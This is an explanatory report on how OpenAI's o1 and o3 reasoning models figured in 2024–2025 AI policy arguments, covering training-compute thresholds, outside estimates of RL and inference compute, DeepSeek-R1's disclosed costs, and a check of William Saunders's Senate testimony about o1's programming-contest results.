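# How OpenAI's o1 and o3 were used as evidence in AI policy arguments, 2024–2025

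## What o1 and o3 are, and what AI rules assumed in 2024

o1 and o3 are two language models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 and o3 that December, and both scored far above its earlier models on tests of mathematics, science and puzzle-solving. The two models soon became evidence in a dispute about law. Some people cited them as a reason to regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day: if capability can jump this fast, governments need rules in place before the next jump. Others cited the same results against regulation, or at least against the rules then on the table. Lawmakers had tied those rules to the size of a model's training run, and the new progress seemed to come from somewhere else.

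### How a language model gets its abilities

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to turn one piece of text into another. Training sets those numbers.

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage. The developer runs the model over an enormous amount of text and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next word better. After enough training, a model given "The capital of France is" rates "Paris" as the most likely next word.

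Post-training is all the training that follows. A developer might show the model thousands of questions paired with good replies, so that it learns to answer a question instead of continuing the text with more questions.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a form of post-training that rewards a model for outputs judged correct or good. For example, the model may attempt the same algebra problem many times, and training strengthens whatever produced the right answers.

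A chain of thought is the text a model writes before its answer. Asked for 17 × 24, it might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then give 408.

Developers pretrain a reasoning model as they would any other language model, then use reinforcement learning (RL) to train it to write a long chain of thought before answering. In the system card for o1, the safety document released with the model, OpenAI (2024) reports that it pretrained o1 on web pages, open datasets, private data from commercial partners and its own datasets, then applied RL at large scale.

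In AI, "compute" means the amount of calculation. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, write that one NVIDIA A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 such chips one week.

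Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained model. It grows with the length of the chain of thought and with the number of samples, or complete attempts at a problem, that the user requests. Asking a model the same question 64 times and taking the most common answer uses about 64 times as much compute as asking once.

### What OpenAI released, and when

- 12 September 2024: OpenAI announced o1 and released an early version, o1-preview, in ChatGPT and to selected developers.
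- 5 December 2024: the full o1 became generally available, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI o3 and o4 explained*, and OpenAI published its system card the same day.
- 20 December 2024: OpenAI announced o3 at the close of a run of product events. ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the ARC-AGI puzzle test, presented the model's result on that test alongside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.
- 16 April 2025: OpenAI (2025) released o3 to paying ChatGPT users and to developers, together with a smaller model, o4-mini.

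OpenAI's September announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), gave separate results for o1-preview, which the public could use, and for o1, which it could not use until December. The o1 figures were mostly higher. A person who cited "o1" that autumn may therefore have been citing a model that outsiders could not try.

OpenAI never sold the version of o3 that ARC Prize tested in December, now known as o3-preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the differences that OpenAI confirmed. The o3 released in April is a different model, accepts images as well as text, is tuned for chat and other products, and uses less inference compute than o3-preview did in the December test. OpenAI also trained o3-preview on part of the ARC-AGI puzzle set, which it did not do directly with the released model.

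### What the three tests measure

Policy arguments about o1 and o3 lean on three benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for comparing models.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a fifteen-problem exam for the strongest high-school mathematics students in the United States, and a high score helps them qualify for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI used it because the best models already did so well on two older mathematics benchmarks that the scores were no longer useful for comparing models. OpenAI reported o1's AIME results for a single sample per problem, a vote among 64 samples, and 1,000 samples ranked by a learned scoring function. Each method gives a different score for the same model, so a quoted AIME score means little without the number of samples.

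GPQA Diamond is a set of hard, graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The comparison between o1 and "PhD-level" experts comes from OpenAI recruiting people with PhDs to answer the same questions. OpenAI cautioned that a model with a high score is better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve, but is not more capable than a PhD in every respect. Later accounts sometimes left out this caution.

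ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The test is meant to measure how well a system handles a kind of task it has not met before, rather than how much it has absorbed from its training text. The name refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for a machine with the general abilities of a person, but the organisation ARC Prize states in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that passing the test does not amount to reaching AGI. ARC Prize keeps 100 of the tasks semi-private to catch models that do well only because they have seen the questions.

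None of the three tests measures a dangerous ability. Most frontier AI rules are about whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and a mathematics exam or a grid puzzle is at best indirect evidence of that.

### Why the rules counted training compute

By 2024, regulators in the European Union and the United States had both settled on compute thresholds, legal triggers set at a given amount of training compute, to identify the models that deserved attention. Heim and Koessler made the fullest case for this approach in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024).

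Heim and Koessler connect training compute to risk in three steps. First, researchers had found that as training compute rises, a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls in a regular way described by scaling laws. Second, lower loss tends to go with better performance on useful tasks. Third, a more capable model can do more harm, because malicious users can do more with it and because more people come to rely on it. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that none of these connections is tight, and they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

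They favour it anyway, largely for practical reasons. A developer can easily calculate its training compute, and can estimate it before training starts, so a regulator may hear about a model before it exists. Cutting compute to stay under a threshold generally produces a worse model, which makes the rule hard to dodge. The company that rents out the chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design. Compute also rises with spending, so a high threshold leaves start-ups and university groups alone. Evaluations of what a model can do would be a better guide to risk, but they are harder to carry out and come too late to serve as the first filter.

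Heim and Koessler wanted the threshold to serve only as a filter. Crossing it would oblige a developer to notify the government and examine the model closely, and the safeguards the developer had to adopt would depend on the results.

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), Nicholas Caputo of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that scaling laws made progress roughly predictable, so a regulator could guess from the size of a planned training run how big an advance was coming. Only a few large companies could afford these runs, so a regulator could monitor them. Caputo calls this the "pretraining paradigm" and argues that nearly every major frontier AI rule, in force or in draft, relied on it.

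Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute. The scaling laws describe pretraining, they noted, while fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller body of data) usually took around 1% as much compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of among big models. Re-measuring compute every time somebody adjusted a model would also be a heavy burden. They accepted that post-training improvements could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Leaving these improvements out was reasonable in early 2024 because they used little compute, even when their effect was large. Heim and Koessler saw that pretraining might one day matter less to a model's final abilities, but expected any such shift to be gradual.

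### The thresholds themselves

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains the threshold as a way to capture the most advanced models, and puts the cost of training at that scale in the tens of millions of euros. Heim and Koessler estimate only about $7 million, but their figure covers only chip rental for the main training run, at a price they call optimistic.

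The Commission can also place a model in the EU's category on the basis of evaluations or other criteria, whatever its compute. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when technical change makes this necessary, but the threshold is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. It applies to the "cumulative" compute used in training, and a recital (one of the Act's explanatory notes) lists fine-tuning and synthetic data generation among the things to include. The EU made this choice before o1 appeared, against Heim and Koessler's advice.

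In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required companies training models above that threshold to tell the government about their training plans, their security measures and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Both figures were meant to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined better criteria. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

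California's Senate Bill 1047 also used a threshold of 10^26 operations. According to the copy of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, the bill covered a model only if its training compute had also cost more than $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's low price for compute, a run would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to cost that much. The supporters' page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* presented this narrow reach as a virtue, since the vast majority of start-ups would have little or no new duty. The bill also applied to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million, but this provision did not reach models that started below the main threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, seventeen days after the release of o1-preview.

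All three texts refer to the compute used to train a model, and none of them counts the compute the finished model uses to answer users.

### The capability-leap argument

Most of the policy uses of o1 and o3 share a common core, even where the people making them disagree about what to do. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it goes like this:

1. o1 and o3 were a capability leap, a rise in what models can do that was much larger than recent releases had led people to expect.
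2. The tests that showed the rise are informative about the abilities that worry regulators.
3. The rise came from RL and inference compute, without a larger pretraining run.
4. A compute threshold picks out risky models only if risk grows with the compute that the threshold counts, and the thresholds of 2024 in practice counted pretraining.
5. Therefore a model can become much more dangerous without crossing any threshold, and regulators may get no warning.

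Each premise can fail separately. ARC Prize supports the claim of a leap, calling the o3 result "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". But it was describing one benchmark and a version of o3 that the public never received, and it said in the same post that the model still failed some very easy tasks. People making the argument often assume, without saying so, that high test scores imply dangerous abilities, and the AIME and ARC-AGI results do little to support that assumption.

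ARC Prize wrote that nobody could have reached the o3 score by putting more compute into GPT-4, OpenAI's earlier model. OpenAI said that the limits on scaling its new method differ substantially from those on pretraining. It also said that o1 kept improving with more RL compute, so the new method still depended on compute, though of a different kind. That complicates the fourth premise. A rule that counts all training compute, as the EU's text does, would cover a large enough RL run, but one that follows Heim and Koessler and counts only pretraining would not. So far, no threshold counts inference compute.

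Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion does not settle whether there should be more regulation or less. Supporters of new rules add that lawmakers are slow, so they should act before the next leap and tie duties to what a model can do. Opponents add that if experts misjudged where progress would come from within a year or two, any measure written into law now is likely to miss its target and burden the wrong companies. Caputo accepts much of the opponents' claim and warns against regulating early and heavily on technical assumptions that can change. He still wants regulation, built on transparency, on other inputs that governments can monitor, and on regulators with more expertise of their own.

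## Where the gains of o1 and o3 came from

The capability-leap argument needs o1 and o3 to have improved "without larger pretraining". People use that phrase loosely, and it can stand for any of these claims:

- OpenAI did not carry out a larger pretraining run for o1 and o3 than for the models before them.
- OpenAI did not spend more training compute in total, counting pretraining and RL together.
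- OpenAI got the higher scores without more compute of any kind, either in training or in answering the questions.

The claim that the gains came without more pretraining compute is probably true of o1 and less certain for o3, and OpenAI has confirmed it for neither. The claim that they came without more total training compute is false, because reinforcement learning uses compute, though it probably added little for o1. The claim that they came without more compute of any kind is also false, because OpenAI reported that o1 scored higher when it spent more compute on each problem.

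### The two compute charts

OpenAI published two scatter plots with o1 in September 2024, both showing the model's accuracy on AIME with one sample per problem. One plots accuracy against the compute OpenAI used for RL, the other against the compute o1 used to think about each problem. The compute axes are logarithmic and the dots in each plot fall close to a straight line, so each tenfold increase in compute raised accuracy by roughly the same amount.

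OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, recovered the scale in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) with the help of a later version that OpenAI labelled with relative compute. Each plot covers a hundredfold increase. On Ord's reading, 100 times more RL compute took o1 from about 33% to 66%, and 100 times more thinking took it from about 20% to 80%. That is roughly 16 points per tenfold increase in RL and 30 points per tenfold increase in thinking. Ord turns this into a rule of thumb: RL compute must grow 10,000-fold to give the gain that a 100-fold increase in thinking gives. (At 16 points per tenfold, the climb from 20% to 80% would take a bit less than 10,000-fold, so the rule is a rounded one.)

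In its o3 launch video, OpenAI showed another chart, using a different version of AIME. It plots o1's scores over a 1,000-fold increase in RL training compute and o3's over a further tenfold increase. Ord reads the scores as rising from about 26% to 88% over the 10,000-fold range, and o3's points continue o1's trend.

This makes it hard to call o3's mathematics result unpredictable. Anyone who had o1's RL curve and knew that the next model would get ten times the RL compute could have extended the curve and predicted a score close to o3's. OpenAI had that curve, but regulators did not. OpenAI first published a plot on the day it announced o1, and nobody outside the company could convert it into FLOP because the compute axis had no numbers. The gain looked sudden to people who followed released models and pretraining runs, but it was fairly steady across RL runs.

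The charts also leave out the step from an ordinary language model to one that gains from long thinking, so they are no evidence about how smooth that step was. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that o1 was compared with, got 9.3% of the AIME problems right with one sample, while the earliest version of o1 on any of these charts already scored about a quarter or a third. The charts don't cover other abilities either. The day after the September announcement, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) put o1-preview at 21.2% on the public ARC-AGI puzzles. That was well above GPT-4o's 9% but about the same as the 21% scored by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model already on sale by that measure, and o1-preview took more than ten times as long per puzzle.

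### What the AIME scores add up to

OpenAI reported these results on the 2024 AIME:

| Model | One sample | Vote among 64 samples | 1,000 samples, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | not reported |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | not reported |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 93% |

OpenAI gives GPT-4o's score as 12%, or 1.8 problems out of 15, in the main text of the announcement and 9.3% in the appendix, and does not explain the difference.

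With one sample each, o1 scores 74.4% and GPT-4o 9.3%, a gap of about 65 points. Voting raises GPT-4o's score by 4 points, to 13.4%, and o1's by 9, to 83.3%. Picking the best of 1,000 samples raises o1's score by roughly another 10 points, to 93%. Comparing that 93% with GPT-4o's single-sample 9.3% gives a gap of about 84 points, but extra samples account for 19 of them, a little over a fifth. Comparing the models' single-sample scores, or their voting scores, is fairer.

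Extra samples look more important if one counts mistakes, since o1 missed about 26% of the problems with one sample and 7% with 1,000. OpenAI's best-known claim about the exam, that o1 "places among the top 500 students in the US", is based on the 1,000-sample score of 13.9 out of 15. With one sample, o1 averaged 11.1. The higher score took about a thousand times as much computing per problem and a learned scoring function, a separately trained component that OpenAI did not describe.

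The other 65 points cannot be attributed to RL alone. Each of o1's samples includes a long chain of thought. OpenAI ran o1 at its maximum thinking setting unless it stated otherwise, and did not publish how much text either model wrote per problem. On Ord's reading of the test-time chart, o1 with the same training scored only about 20% when it had a hundredth of the compute to think with, so much of its lead depends on thinking for longer.

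But GPT-4o might have gained little from the same amount of thinking, because o1 learned through RL to make good use of a long chain of thought. Separating the effect of RL from the effect of longer thinking would require scores for both models, each with short and long thinking. OpenAI's table has only two of these four scores, GPT-4o answering normally and o1 thinking at full length.

The straight line on the test-time chart does not settle where the gains came from either. ARC Prize pointed out that the programmer Ryan Greenblatt had found the same pattern on ARC-AGI with plain GPT-4o. He had the model write 2,048 candidate programs per puzzle, tested each against the worked examples, and reached 43%, with accuracy rising steadily with the logarithm of the number of programs. Ord makes a similar point in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*. He guesses that o1 does better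 than brute force, since otherwise OpenAI probably wouldn't have needed so long to build it, but he finds little support for this in the data OpenAI released.

### Separating RL from longer thinking

Outsiders have come closest to the missing comparison with two Anthropic models. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord took Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which users can run with different amounts of thinking, and assumed that Anthropic had built it from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He plotted a line of 3.7's accuracy against the length of its answers and measured how far below it the older model fell. That gap is the gain from training at equal answer length. The rest of the gain came from longer answers, up to about 30 times as long.

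| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (a practice exam) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the compute behind AI models, had compared the same pair of models and found a more even split. Its *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes to RL all of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain over the older model with thinking mode off, which is roughly half of the total gain. Ord objects that even in that mode the newer model writes about twice as much as the older one, so some of the gain Epoch AI attributed to training came from longer outputs. Epoch AI had acknowledged this problem.

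Ord's split is better for working out costs, because users pay for longer thinking on every question. But it is a poor guide to what caused the gain. Ord himself says that the model could not have used the extra length without RL. Both analyses also rest on a guess about Anthropic's base model, and neither measures o1.

### What outsiders know about the base models and compute

OpenAI has not disclosed which pretrained model it built o1 or o3 on, or how much compute it used for pretraining or for RL. Apart from the o3 chart, every figure below is an outside estimate.

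Epoch AI calls GPT-4o the "likely predecessor" of o1 and considers both GPT-4o and the newer GPT-4.1 plausible predecessors of o3. If OpenAI used GPT-4.1, some of o3's improvement may come from a new pretraining run, and outsiders do not know how the size of that run compares with GPT-4o's. For the scale of pretraining, Ord uses a figure of about 10^25 FLOP from Epoch AI's 2024 data. This is a round number for models of that generation, not a measurement of GPT-4o, and it matches the EU's threshold. Epoch AI also estimates that o3's training compute was less than three times that of GPT-4, released in March 2023.

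Epoch AI thinks it most likely that OpenAI trained its early reasoning models with under 20% more compute than the ordinary models beneath them. To say how much that small addition achieved, it worked out a "compute-equivalent gain":

1. Fit a curve that relates the pretraining compute of OpenAI's ordinary models to their scores on a benchmark.
2. Find the point on the curve that matches the reasoning model's score, and read off the compute.
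3. Divide that by the compute of the ordinary model it was built on.

GPT-4o would have needed about nine times the pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. Across several tests and models, the central estimate is about 10 times the compute, with a range from 1 to 100, and Epoch AI calls the figures "highly uncertain". OpenAI has usually increased training compute about a hundredfold between GPT generations, so a tenfold gain is worth about half a generation. That is a large gain for so little extra training, and it supports the claim that o1 made a leap. But the method counts everything that longer thinking adds as a gain from training.

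OpenAI's only direct statement about o3's compute is a chart from its launch, which shows o3 with ten times the compute of o1. The presenters did not explain what kind of compute the axis counted. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* concludes that it is "almost certainly" RL compute alone. The earliest o1 on the chart has about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute but still scores around 25% on AIME, which would be very unlikely if the axis counted all training compute. It is therefore misleading to say that o3 as a whole used ten times the compute of o1. Ord illustrates this with made-up but reasonable numbers. If RL raised o1's total training compute to 1.01 times the pretraining figure, ten times as much RL would raise o3's to 1.1 times.

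None of this includes the compute spent on research. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports, based on press accounts, that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users. A final RL run that used little compute may have followed a lot of compute-heavy trial and error. Answering questions also took more compute. Ord notes in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) that on ARC-AGI OpenAI had o3 use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

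### DeepSeek-R1, the documented case

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published the chip time used to train a base model and the reasoning model built on it, which OpenAI has not done. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took 2.664 million chip-hours on NVIDIA's H800s. The full training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

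DeepSeek then produced a first reasoning model, R1-Zero, by applying RL directly to the pretrained base (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). At each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions in mathematics, coding and logic. A program checked the final answers and whether the model had used the required format, but not the reasoning. The training method, GRPO, then scored each attempt relative to the others at the same question by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all 16 get the same format reward, a correct attempt scores about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes correct attempts more likely and wrong ones less likely. Over 10,400 steps the model made about 5.3 million attempts, so much of the work in RL is running the model to generate them.

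During reinforcement learning (RL), R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one sample, and to 86.7% when DeepSeek combined several samples by vote. Those scores are close to o1's 74.4% and 83.3%. The RL run took about 101,000 H800 hours, or 3.8% of the hours DeepSeek had spent pretraining V3. Including the further steps that produced the final DeepSeek-R1, the total was 147,000 hours, about 5.5% of the pretraining hours, and cost $294,000.

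This is the best evidence that a model can improve enormously on a mathematics exam with the same pretraining run and slightly more training compute. It does not prove that OpenAI did the same, but it makes the usual account of o1 believable. The result also has limits that matter to the policy argument:

- The base model did much of the work. DeepSeek writes that its pretraining text held a great deal of mathematics and code, along with many answers that OpenAI's models had written and people had posted online. The base could already produce plausible solutions, and RL picked out and strengthened the good ones.
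- The costs leave out preparation. DeepSeek first tried the method on a smaller model with older chips, and its table does not include those hours.
- Progress was not perfectly smooth. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt, from 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 65,536, and accuracy and length both jumped. Here too, the gain from RL came together with a gain from longer thinking.

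DeepSeek's figures also provide a check on outside estimates. Before DeepSeek disclosed them, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI had estimated that the RL stage of R1 cost about $1 million and used 6 × 10^23 FLOP, around 20% of the cost of pretraining. The actual cost was less than a third of that $1 million. DeepSeek first revealed it in the supplement to its revised paper, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Estimates for o1 and o3 deserve at least as much caution, since DeepSeek was unusually open.

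Other developers' RL stages vary widely in size. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists about 258,000 H800 hours, or $0.53 million, for MiniMax-M1, another Chinese model. Epoch AI estimates that RL for NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining its base model, and RL for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning less than 0.01%. NVIDIA and Microsoft had first trained these models on reasoning text written by other companies' reasoning models, so part of the work had already been done elsewhere. Their low RL figures are therefore a poor guide to the cost of developing such capabilities first.

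### How far RL can scale

Gains from reinforcement learning (RL) were cheap in 2024 because spending on it started from almost nothing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on RL, that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for "huge gains", and that companies were racing to spend hundreds of millions. Epoch AI notes that he was partly guessing about his competitors.

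Ord calculated how quickly tenfold increases in RL compute stop being a small addition to total training compute. Suppose RL starts at 1% of pretraining compute. The first tenfold increase raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining figure, a rise of 9%. The next raises it from 1.1 to 2, nearly doubling it, and the one after that raises it from 2 to 11, a factor of 5.5. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI showed a chart suggesting that its Grok 4 model already used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. In November 2025 Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to that point but had not quite reached it.

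Ord then estimates how much more RL would match one GPT generation, which is 100 times more pretraining. Two earlier studies suggest that this increase in pretraining is worth roughly 1,000 times more inference, or three tenfold increases. RL needs about twice as many tenfold increases as inference does, so it would have to grow about a millionfold. If RL already costs as much as pretraining, no company could pay for that. Ord concludes that a jump or two remained, after which further progress through RL would be too expensive.

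The evidence for this conclusion is limited. The RL slope comes from one company's charts for one mathematics exam, with some support from comparisons between o1, o3 and GPT-5. Andy Jones's study, one of the two behind the inference figure, was about board games. In September 2025, Epoch AI judged that, with the new methods, tripling post-training compute had been at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, whereas by Ord's ratios, tripling RL compute would be only as useful as multiplying pretraining compute by about 1.4. The estimates may differ partly because they cover different periods, since the early gains were the easiest.

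*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, replies directly to Ord's broader claim that recent progress comes mostly from spending more at the time of use (inference scaling). It argues that a model that takes on longer tasks will naturally use more compute, just as a person would charge more for a longer job. It therefore considers the model's cost as a fraction of what a human would charge. If a new model does better at the same low fraction, it argues, the gain did not come from inference scaling. The reply applies best to later models that do hours of software work. It applies less to o1's AIME results, because the problems stayed the same size and the model used more compute on each.

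### Whether pretraining growth resumed

By early 2025 many people believed that pretraining had stopped scaling. In his essay for Forethought, Ord relied on press reports in which unnamed employees of leading companies described modest gains from models much larger than GPT-4. OpenAI nevertheless trained GPT-4.5 with considerably more compute than GPT-4, and it released GPT-5 in August 2025.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 was the first GPT to use less training compute than its predecessor. Until the autumn of 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times more on pretraining than on post-training. New methods then let them cut pretraining roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pretraining plus $2 million of post-training could match $200 million plus $2 million. OpenAI could have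 applied the same methods to a model the size of GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time than competition allowed. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining if it had followed the old trend.

GPT-5 was the clearest case yet of a better model from less training compute, and it is stronger evidence for the capability-leap argument than o1. But the estimate of its training compute covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks the total compute behind GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from around $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

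Epoch AI expected the dip in training compute to be brief. Once post-training is as large as pretraining, a company that wants to keep scaling has to increase its whole training budget, so GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there is no reliable estimate of its training compute, so the forecast remains unconfirmed. Even if the forecast is right, that will not show that pretraining grew again, because the extra compute could have gone into RL.

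Research from 2026 gives some reason to expect developers to want both pretraining and RL. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained small models under fixed compute budgets to find the best split between the two. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. For larger models, more RL hardly improved the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, and sometimes lowered it, while more pretraining could still raise it. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and Lee, 2026) uses a simplified mathematical model in which the best share for RL does not simply rise with the budget, and too little pretraining data limits performance in later stages too. These results come from tiny models and idealised mathematics, a long way from GPT-6,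 but they suggest that the gains of 2024 drew on pretraining that companies had already paid for, and that RL on a fixed base model will eventually have little left to improve.

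## William Saunders's Senate testimony on o1, September 2024

On 17 September 2024, five days after OpenAI announced o1, William Saunders cited the model to a US Senate subcommittee as a reason to regulate AI companies. Saunders had worked at OpenAI for three years, on a team that worked on ways to help people understand and control AI systems. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the hearing. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024), the other witnesses were Helen Toner, Margaret Mitchell and David Evan Harris. Toner had sat on OpenAI's board, Mitchell had worked at Google, and Harris had worked at Meta.

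Saunders had resigned in February, seven months before o1 appeared, and he did not claim inside knowledge of it. Readers can therefore check his statements about the model against what OpenAI had published that week.

### The argument

Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, argued roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI's new system "leaps from failing to qualify to winning a gold medal" in an international computer science contest that he had spent years training for in high school.
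2. Significant gaps remain, but it is plausible that a company could build AGI "in as little as three years". He used OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.
3. AGI could cause catastrophic harm, for example by conducting cyberattacks on its own or helping someone create a new biological weapon. o1 is the first system to show steps towards the biological risk.
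4. Without rigorous testing, developers might miss dangerous abilities like this one, and OpenAI has repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour.
5. Congress should therefore require third-party testing before and after release, with shared results. It should also require transparency, set up an independent oversight body, and give employees who report problems legal protection and a clear point of contact.

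### The gold medal

Saunders did not name the contest, but the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a yearly programming contest for secondary-school students, is the only one in OpenAI's announcement that fits his description. In 2024 contestants had ten hours to solve six problems and could submit up to 50 programs for each. A contestant's score is the sum of their best results on each problem's subtasks, up to a maximum of 600 points.

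OpenAI did not enter o1 itself. It entered o1-ioi, a system it had made by continuing o1's RL on hard programming problems. OpenAI described how the system chose its submissions in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a paper from the following February:

1. The model wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask.
2. It wrote 256 test inputs for each subtask, and the system grouped together the programs that gave identical outputs on all of them.
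3. The system ranked the groups using a learned scoring function, the contest's public tests and the model's own tests. OpenAI had tuned the ranking on problems from earlier years.
4. The system submitted up to 50 programs per problem, beginning with the hardest subtasks, and moved on from a subtask once a program had earned full marks.

OpenAI's results on the 2024 problems, including a later test of o3, were:

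| System | Submissions per problem | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, programs picked at random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, programs picked by the system | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi, no selection | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | 395.64 |

Under contest rules, o1-ioi scored 213, four points short of a bronze medal, and ranked in the 49th percentile. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025), which compares language models with human medallists, gives the 2024 cut-offs as 217 points for bronze, 289 for silver and 360 for gold.

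o1-ioi passed the gold threshold, by about two points, only when OpenAI let it make 10,000 submissions per problem, 200 times the limit. The contest counts the best attempt, so anyone who can submit thousands of programs can rely on the official grader to find the right one. The score of 362 therefore shows that the model had written gold-level programs among its submissions. A human contestant also has to choose which programs to submit, and o1-ioi was much weaker at that.

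OpenAI had reported all of these o1-ioi scores and conditions on 12 September. It had also described the 362.14 score as "above the gold medal threshold", so a hurried reader could have concluded that the model had earned a gold medal. Saunders could accurately have told the senators that a version of o1 with extra programming training had performed about as well as the middle contestant at the IOI, which would still have been striking, though well below gold.

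"Failing to qualify" is harder to check, because OpenAI published no IOI score for an older model. The closest evidence is OpenAI's simulated contests on Codeforces, a competitive programming website. GPT-4o ranked in the 11th percentile of human competitors, o1-preview in the 62nd, o1 in the 89th and o1-ioi, without its full selection procedure, in the 93rd. A programmer in the 11th percentile would have little hope of qualifying for the IOI, so the phrase is reasonable as a loose description of GPT-4o. Saunders may also have confused the IOI with the AIME, a qualifying exam on which o1 had done far better.

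### Later results on the same contest

OpenAI's February 2025 paper reported a result that would have justified the word "gold", though for a different model. o3 scored 395.64 on the 2024 problems with 50 submissions per problem. The procedure was also much simpler. o3 made 1,024 attempts at each whole problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had used the most compute. o3 often checked its solution by writing a slower program that was easy to get right and comparing the two programs' answers.

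OpenAI ran this test itself, after the contest, on an unreleased version of o3. It says that o3's training data ended before the contest and that it searched the data for the problems. In *Humanity's Last Code Exam*, other models scored far lower on the same contest. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 138, o3-mini 133 and o4-mini 89, all well short of bronze.

AI systems have since surpassed the result Saunders described. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues reached gold level on the 2025 IOI problems with a model anyone can download, using a method much like o1-ioi's (*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, 2025). *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports that a system scored 535.4 live at the 2026 contest under the students' time limits, 37 points more than the best student.

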